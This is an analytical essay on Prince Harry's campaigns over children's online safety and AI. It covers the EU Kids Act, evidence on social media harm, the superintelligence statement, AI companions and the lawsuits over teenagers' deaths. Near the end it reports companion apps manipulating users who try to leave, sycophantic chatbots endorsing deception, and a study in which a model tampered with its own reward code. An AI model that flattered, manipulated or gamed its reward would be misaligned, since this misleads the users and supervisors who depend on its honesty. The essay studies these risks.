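Harry backed the EU Kids Act at the European Parliament in Brussels on 10 November 2026, when the Lost Screen Memorial opened there. He mainly called for reversing the burden of proof. "Companies should have to demonstrate that it is safe for children," he said of their products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Prince Harry opens Lost Screen Memorial and backs the EU Kids Act*). He thought the voluntary approach had failed, according to Ancsy (2026, *Harry herceg az EP-ben*).

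He also asked for a ban on infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps swiping. Young people had told him that things got worse with endless short videos. He wanted the law to treat a seven-year-old differently from a 15-year-old, and said age limits alone "cannot be the answer". He criticised Meta, Google and TikTok for suing California over a new law against addictive features. Euronews' *Harry and Meghan take their fight against Big Tech to Brussels* (2026) reported that people in the audience kept scrolling while he attacked social media "brainwashing".

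Prince Harry said some families had waited up to eight years for access to the phone of a child who had died by suicide. He also claimed that most people who run social media companies keep their own children off the platforms "because they know the dangers", according to The Brussels Times' *Prince Harry urges EU to put children before social media profit* (2026). The evidence for this claim is anecdotal. His speech was mainly about social media, though the Kids Act also covers AI chatbots.

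### What the EU Kids Act would require

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would bar children under 13 from having their own accounts on social media or video-sharing services, though parents could give them controlled access to some videos made for young children. Children aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" set up and supervised by a parent. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that teenagers could open their own accounts from 15 and that the safety rules would protect them until 18. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that services would have to cap the use of mini accounts at an hour a day and limit their contacts.

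The design rules are closer to what Harry asked for. Platforms could not use features likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Galissaire lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw children back, and rewards they lose if they stay away. The rules would protect every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18, which goes some way towards the burden of proof Harry asked for. They would also cover games, app stores and chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that fines could reach 6 percent.

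Some of this is already EU policy. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors, and the Commission has made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over addictive design. Both companies reject the findings, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission President von der Leyen pledges EU-wide social media ban*. The new Act would turn much of the Commission's existing guidance into binding rules, making it harder for companies to dispute what the law requires.

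The Act still needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the member states. The Parliament is likely to want a higher age limit, because it called for a minimum of 16 in November 2025, according to its press release *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. National ministers discussed the proposal on 20 November 2026. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* that there was broad support for the design rules and majority support for an age limit, but strong doubts about mini accounts. Austria feared they would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands pointed out that some children have less parental support than others. Germany and Italy liked the graduated approach.

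### Does platform design harm children?

Archewell's case relies partly on a claim that American teenagers who use social media for more than three hours a day face twice the risk of poor mental health. The figure comes from Kira Riehm and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and followed them for about a year. They adjusted for earlier mental health problems, which makes the result stronger than one from a survey done at a single point in time. But they could not adjust for everything, and a lonely or bullied child may both spend more time online and become depressed.

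Better evidence of causation comes from Facebook's staggered launch at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived, with colleges still without it serving as a control group. Facebook worsened the paper's index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This fits poorly with the argument about design, because most of the effect predates the news feed and all of it predates infinite scroll on Facebook. The researchers thought the most likely cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

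Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials before the 2020 US election, one with about 20,000 Facebook users and the other with about 15,000 Instagram users. They paid some participants to leave the platform for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. An effect of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd. The participants were adults, though the Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

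Sceptics can also cite large studies. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 12,000 younger children in the United States and did find that increases in a child's social media use came before increases in depressive symptoms, but the association was small.

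Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and concluded that they did not show harm. His average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. That is larger than the effects Allcott and colleagues found, and many of the experiments he pooled were too small to reliably detect an effect of this size, so the two results disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

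Social media probably makes the average young person slightly unhappier. Even if the average effect is small, a few may be severely harmed. In financial sextortion, criminals get sexual images from a child and then demand money. Between October 2021 and March 2023, US authorities identified at least 12,600 child victims and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime. The cause of this harm is fairly clear, and so is the role of design, because a stranger needs some way to find and message the child.

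The evidence on infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms is thinner. Some adult users of Facebook and Instagram spent much less time on the platforms after Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched them to a chronological feed, so algorithms do hold people's attention. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about the age of 10 and found that those whose use became increasingly compulsive had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behaviour, while total screen time did not predict it. This fits Harry's theory, but distress may also cause compulsive use. The best test would be to turn off infinite scroll for a random group of teenagers and track their mental health for several months. Platforms could easily run that trial, which is a good argument for making them open their data to outside researchers.

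### Age limits

Australia has gone further than the Commission proposes. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had more than one account.

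This shows that platforms can find many under-age accounts when the law requires it, but not how many children stopped using social media. Within days, teenagers were telling reporters how they had fooled the age checks. Effects on mental health will be harder to measure because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no obvious control group.

One of Estonia's main objections to an EU limit is that children would evade it. Its culture minister, Heidy Purga, argued in November that bans could create a false sense of security, Ströbele Romero reported. Its education minister, Kristina Kallas, wants governments to regulate platforms instead of making children responsible for the harm, according to JURIST's *EU Commission announces age-based restrictions for minors across social media platforms* (2026). A limit that some children evade may still help. Children join social media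 partly because their friends are there, so each child who stays off makes it easier for others to stay off too.

Purga also said that some children find support and understanding only on the internet. Losing that support seems to be the most serious harm a ban could cause, for instance to a gay teenager with a hostile family. Australia exempts messaging services and services that mainly provide health support or education, so some of this support remains available, but a teenager who has not yet met anyone sympathetic may find it harder to do so. Teenagers who rely on online support may also be at greater risk from bullying and self-harm content, so it is unclear whether a ban would leave them better or worse off.

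Privacy is a problem for adults too, because a service cannot identify the 14-year-olds without checking other people's ages. The EU's data protection authority has warned about the Act's age checks. The Commission's answer is an app that lets people prove their age without revealing more than necessary. The European's *EU says 'time for change' on child social media safety* describes the app as part of the Commission's existing programme. Using it would be much better than uploading a passport to every platform, provided that platforms accept it and nobody can trace the checks back to the user.

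Age limits also restrict teenagers' freedom to speak and read. In November 2025, two Australian 15-year-olds challenged the ban in the country's High Court, arguing that it violated the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Carola van Rijnsoever, the Dutch representative at the November meeting, accepted that limits restrict freedom but said they were necessary as long as social media was unsafe for children.

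Harry and Meghan take a similar view. When Britain announced new child safety measures in June 2026, the couple welcomed them as better than inaction, but said in their office's *UK Takes A Step Toward Online Safety* (2026) that such measures "do not fix the problem at its source". On this point they are closer to Estonia than their support for the Kids Act might suggest. Design rules would also help the 15- to 17-year-olds who could have full accounts under the Act.

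## Artificial intelligence, from the superintelligence statement to the call for a slowdown

Harry's public remarks on AI go back at least to August 2024, when it was a side issue in his campaign against misinformation. On a panel in Bogotá that month, he said "AI is scary" and that many people were frightened and uncertain, MTV Lebanon reported. He then turned to social media, which he thought would keep people divided unless it changed how it worked. The Archewell Foundation helped organise the event, which focused on online safety in the Global South, according to The Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's *Building a Responsible Digital Future* (2024).

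Prince Harry made a more specific complaint at a mental health gala in New York on 9 October 2025, when he talked about Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Staff from the campaign group ParentsTogether had posed as children on it and encountered harmful interactions about every five minutes, according to the Nashua Telegraph (2025). Thirteen days later he signed a statement about a very different danger, superintelligence.

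### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the statement on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

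The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Such a system would have to be better than the best people at nearly every mental task, including mathematics, negotiation and AI research, so a program that beats everyone only at chess would not count.

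Both conditions must be met, so even strong public support would not be enough to lift the ban while scientists still disagreed. The statement does not specify how much agreement is enough or who would judge it. The institute's best-known earlier letter, from March 2023, was more precise. It called for AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs continued. The ban proposed in 2025 has no end date and could last for decades if researchers never agreed.

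The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement had at least 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

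The institute also released a US poll in which 64 percent of people wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he subtracted the 5 percent to get that figure, he overstated the result, because many of the others may want only ordinary safety rules. The 64 percent figure is better, and is still a clear majority.

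### Harry's note

Harry added a personal note, which Fortune (2025) printed. "The future of AI should serve humanity, not replace it," he wrote. He thought the test of progress would be "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer", and warned that there was no second chance.

The contrast between serving and replacing people does not match what the statement would ban. AI far short of superintelligence can replace a translator or an illustrator, and a superintelligence might, in principle, serve people extremely well. Harry did not say what he feared AI would replace. It could be people's jobs, their friendships, their control over governments or the human species, and these would need very different policies. He also did not say who should steer AI.

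His warning about second chances is more useful because it gives a reason to act in advance. Societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. That method fails if the first serious accident does permanent damage.

### Objections to the statement

A common complaint is that nobody knows exactly what the statement would ban. Even the institute has used two definitions. The statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's press release uses "most", and a system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one. A ban would also have to take effect before anyone built such a system, so regulators would need to predict what a system could do before its developers had finished training it.

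The organisers can reply that their stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, not to draft a law. That is a reasonable aim for a petition, though it leaves most of the drafting to legislators. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, went further and said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". He seems to have in mind something like drug licensing, where a company may not sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe.

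Unlike drug companies, however, scientists could not run trials under a ban, because they would have no superintelligence to test. Bengio answers that researchers must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". They could make some progress through theory and experiments on weaker systems, but it is unclear how far the results would apply to a much more capable one.

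Enforcement would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could find the largest sites. But limits on computing power get weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply.

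Rivalry with China is probably the most serious practical problem, since a ban in the United States alone might only change who builds superintelligence first. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, neither government showed much interest in slowing down, AP reported. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. If he is right, winning the race is worthless, but this will persuade the two governments only if both come to share his pessimism about keeping control of AI.

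David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, worried more generally that burdensome regulation would slow a promising industry. Tegmark replied that controls on superintelligence were compatible with advancing AI safely, according to China Daily (2025). This is true of medical tools and most other current products, but less true of companies whose stated goal is superintelligence.

Harry and many of the other famous signatories have no expertise in AI, so their signatures are not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. The case for that has to rest on people like Hinton and Bengio. But the second condition, public consent, is not a technical matter, and Harry can ask for it as well as anyone. Celebrity signatures can still make the message less clear. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his by complaining about AI that grooms children and sells advertising, which does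 not require superintelligence.

### The 2026 Clinton speech

Harry made both complaints in one speech on 23 September 2026, at the same annual meeting where he had attacked social media companies two years earlier. He began by saying that social media had learned to capture people's attention, whereas AI was learning "how to enter our relationships". Tanno (2026), in *Prince Harry calls AI the 'ultimate sycophant'*, quotes the central line: "It doesn't just want your attention, it wants your attachment."

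He then described the chatbot as a confidant that remembers its user and claims to understand them. He called it "the ultimate sycophant" and said the difference mattered enormously for a child. Sycophancy in AI is a system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. An adult may recognise flattery and discount it, but a lonely 13-year-old has less experience to judge it by.

He then said that technology companies' systems are meant to "find you, hook you, exploit you, break and then blame you", and that the companies distance themselves from what they have built by blaming parents and children. He cited a lawsuit over teenagers' deaths.

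He then called for slower AI development and for innovation built around trust and safety, partly because he thought the technology was moving faster than researchers could follow. He also said that even the people building AI were warning about what would happen "if capability outruns safety and human control".

A teleprompter fault interrupted the speech just after Harry said that "we do not have years for what comes next", according to Geo News' *Prince Harry's witty comeback after AI interrupts his major speech* (2026). He came back later to finish it and joked that AI had got into his speech.

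The speech contains two independent arguments. The first is that existing chatbots are harming children, and the second is that people may lose control of much more capable systems later. Someone could accept the first and think the second is science fiction, or worry about extinction and consider AI companions fairly harmless.

### Are AI companions bad for children?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

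There is good evidence that some companies design AI companions to keep users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the app responded with an emotionally manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with American adults, these messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six apps, made for well-being, did not use these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

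Sycophancy is also real, and it comes partly from how companies train chatbots. Developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being told they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback.

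Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots flattering users.

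Evidence that AI companions make people lonelier is much more mixed. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, and the study had no group without a chatbot. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short run.

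All of these experiments were on adults, while Harry's argument is about children. The closest test is by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025), who showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot conversation about an everyday social problem. In one the chatbot talked like a caring friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human. More children preferred the friendly version, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. This supports Harry's worry that companions appeal most to vulnerable children, but the children only read transcripts, so the study cannot show that using a companion harms them.

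The ParentsTogether test that Harry cited is weaker evidence. Its adult testers recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on Character.AI. That is strong evidence that the company's safeguards failed, but little indication of how often ordinary children have such conversations. ParentsTogether is also an Archewell partner.

Harry's description of the products is therefore mostly right, and his concern about flattery is well founded. His claim that companions are even more dangerous to young people than social media goes beyond the evidence, because no good study has compared the two. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, so researchers may be able to learn more by comparing how its heaviest teenage users fared afterwards with how similar teenagers who never used it did.

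### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

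The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Harry's charge that companies "blame you" seems fair in light of this response, at least in this case. But a court can legitimately consider whether the product caused a death, and a company has to be able to argue its side.

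Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general followed in October, when the company also faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

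A platform in the social media trials can say that somebody else wrote the harmful post. The companies in these cases probably can't rely on Section 230 as easily, because their own chatbots generate the words. Families still have to prove causation, which is difficult when a child was already in distress.

### Control and the companies' proposals

Harry's second argument relies on the testimony of people who build AI, and he is right that they are worried. Shortly before his speech, an Anthropic employee had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, Tanno reported. That figure is one person's judgement and nobody can check it against past cases, but it is still alarming coming from someone inside a leading company.

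By the end of 2026 some of the companies were proposing limits themselves. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

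Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error at tasks. Extensive training of this kind could make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so the model could stay under the limit.

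Like the first condition of the statement Harry signed, OpenAI's proposal requires evidence of safety before development goes further. Unlike the statement, it does not require public buy-in, and the companies would agree on limits to their own work. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, speaking at the same conference as Harry, backed a more modest proposal to require that developers be able to shut their systems down, AP reported.

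### Would a slowdown solve both problems?

A slowdown fits the second argument much better than the first. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, when chatbots were far less capable than they are now. If every lab had stopped improving its models that month, companies could have kept selling companion chatbots to children. Protecting children requires changes to products already on sale, such as age limits, less flattery and reliable responses to a child who mentions suicide.

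The couple have backed narrow rules of this kind. *Can we all agree technology should not enable predators to target children?* (2026), from the Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, praised Minnesota's ban on "nudification" apps, which generate nude images of people without their consent. The state's senate passed the ban 65 to 0. A law like this can work however fast AI develops. Some young people may also prefer targeted rules to a general slowdown. Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a young participant at a British policy meeting in April 2026 who called it "unrealistic to eradicate" AI and wanted more assertive regulation in support of innovation.

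Rules for children's products would do little about loss of control, which could begin with a system a company is still testing before release.

There is some overlap, though. A slowdown would give researchers time, and Harry is right that they need it, because a study that follows children for two years will describe chatbots that companies have since replaced. Sycophancy may also matter for control, because a model that has learned to win approval may mislead the people who supervise it. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, the first by flattery. In 45 of 32,768 trials, it then tampered with the code that calculated its reward, which nobody had trained it to do. The rate is tiny and the setting was artificial, but a model trained only to be helpful never did this in 100,000 trials.

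In November, Harry told the European Parliament that companies should have to show their products are safe. That principle would cover both AI companions and superintelligence, but it is much easier to apply to companions. Nobody yet knows what test a superintelligence would have to pass, whereas a regulator could require a company to test how its chatbot responds to a distressed 13-year-old and refuse approval if it fails.
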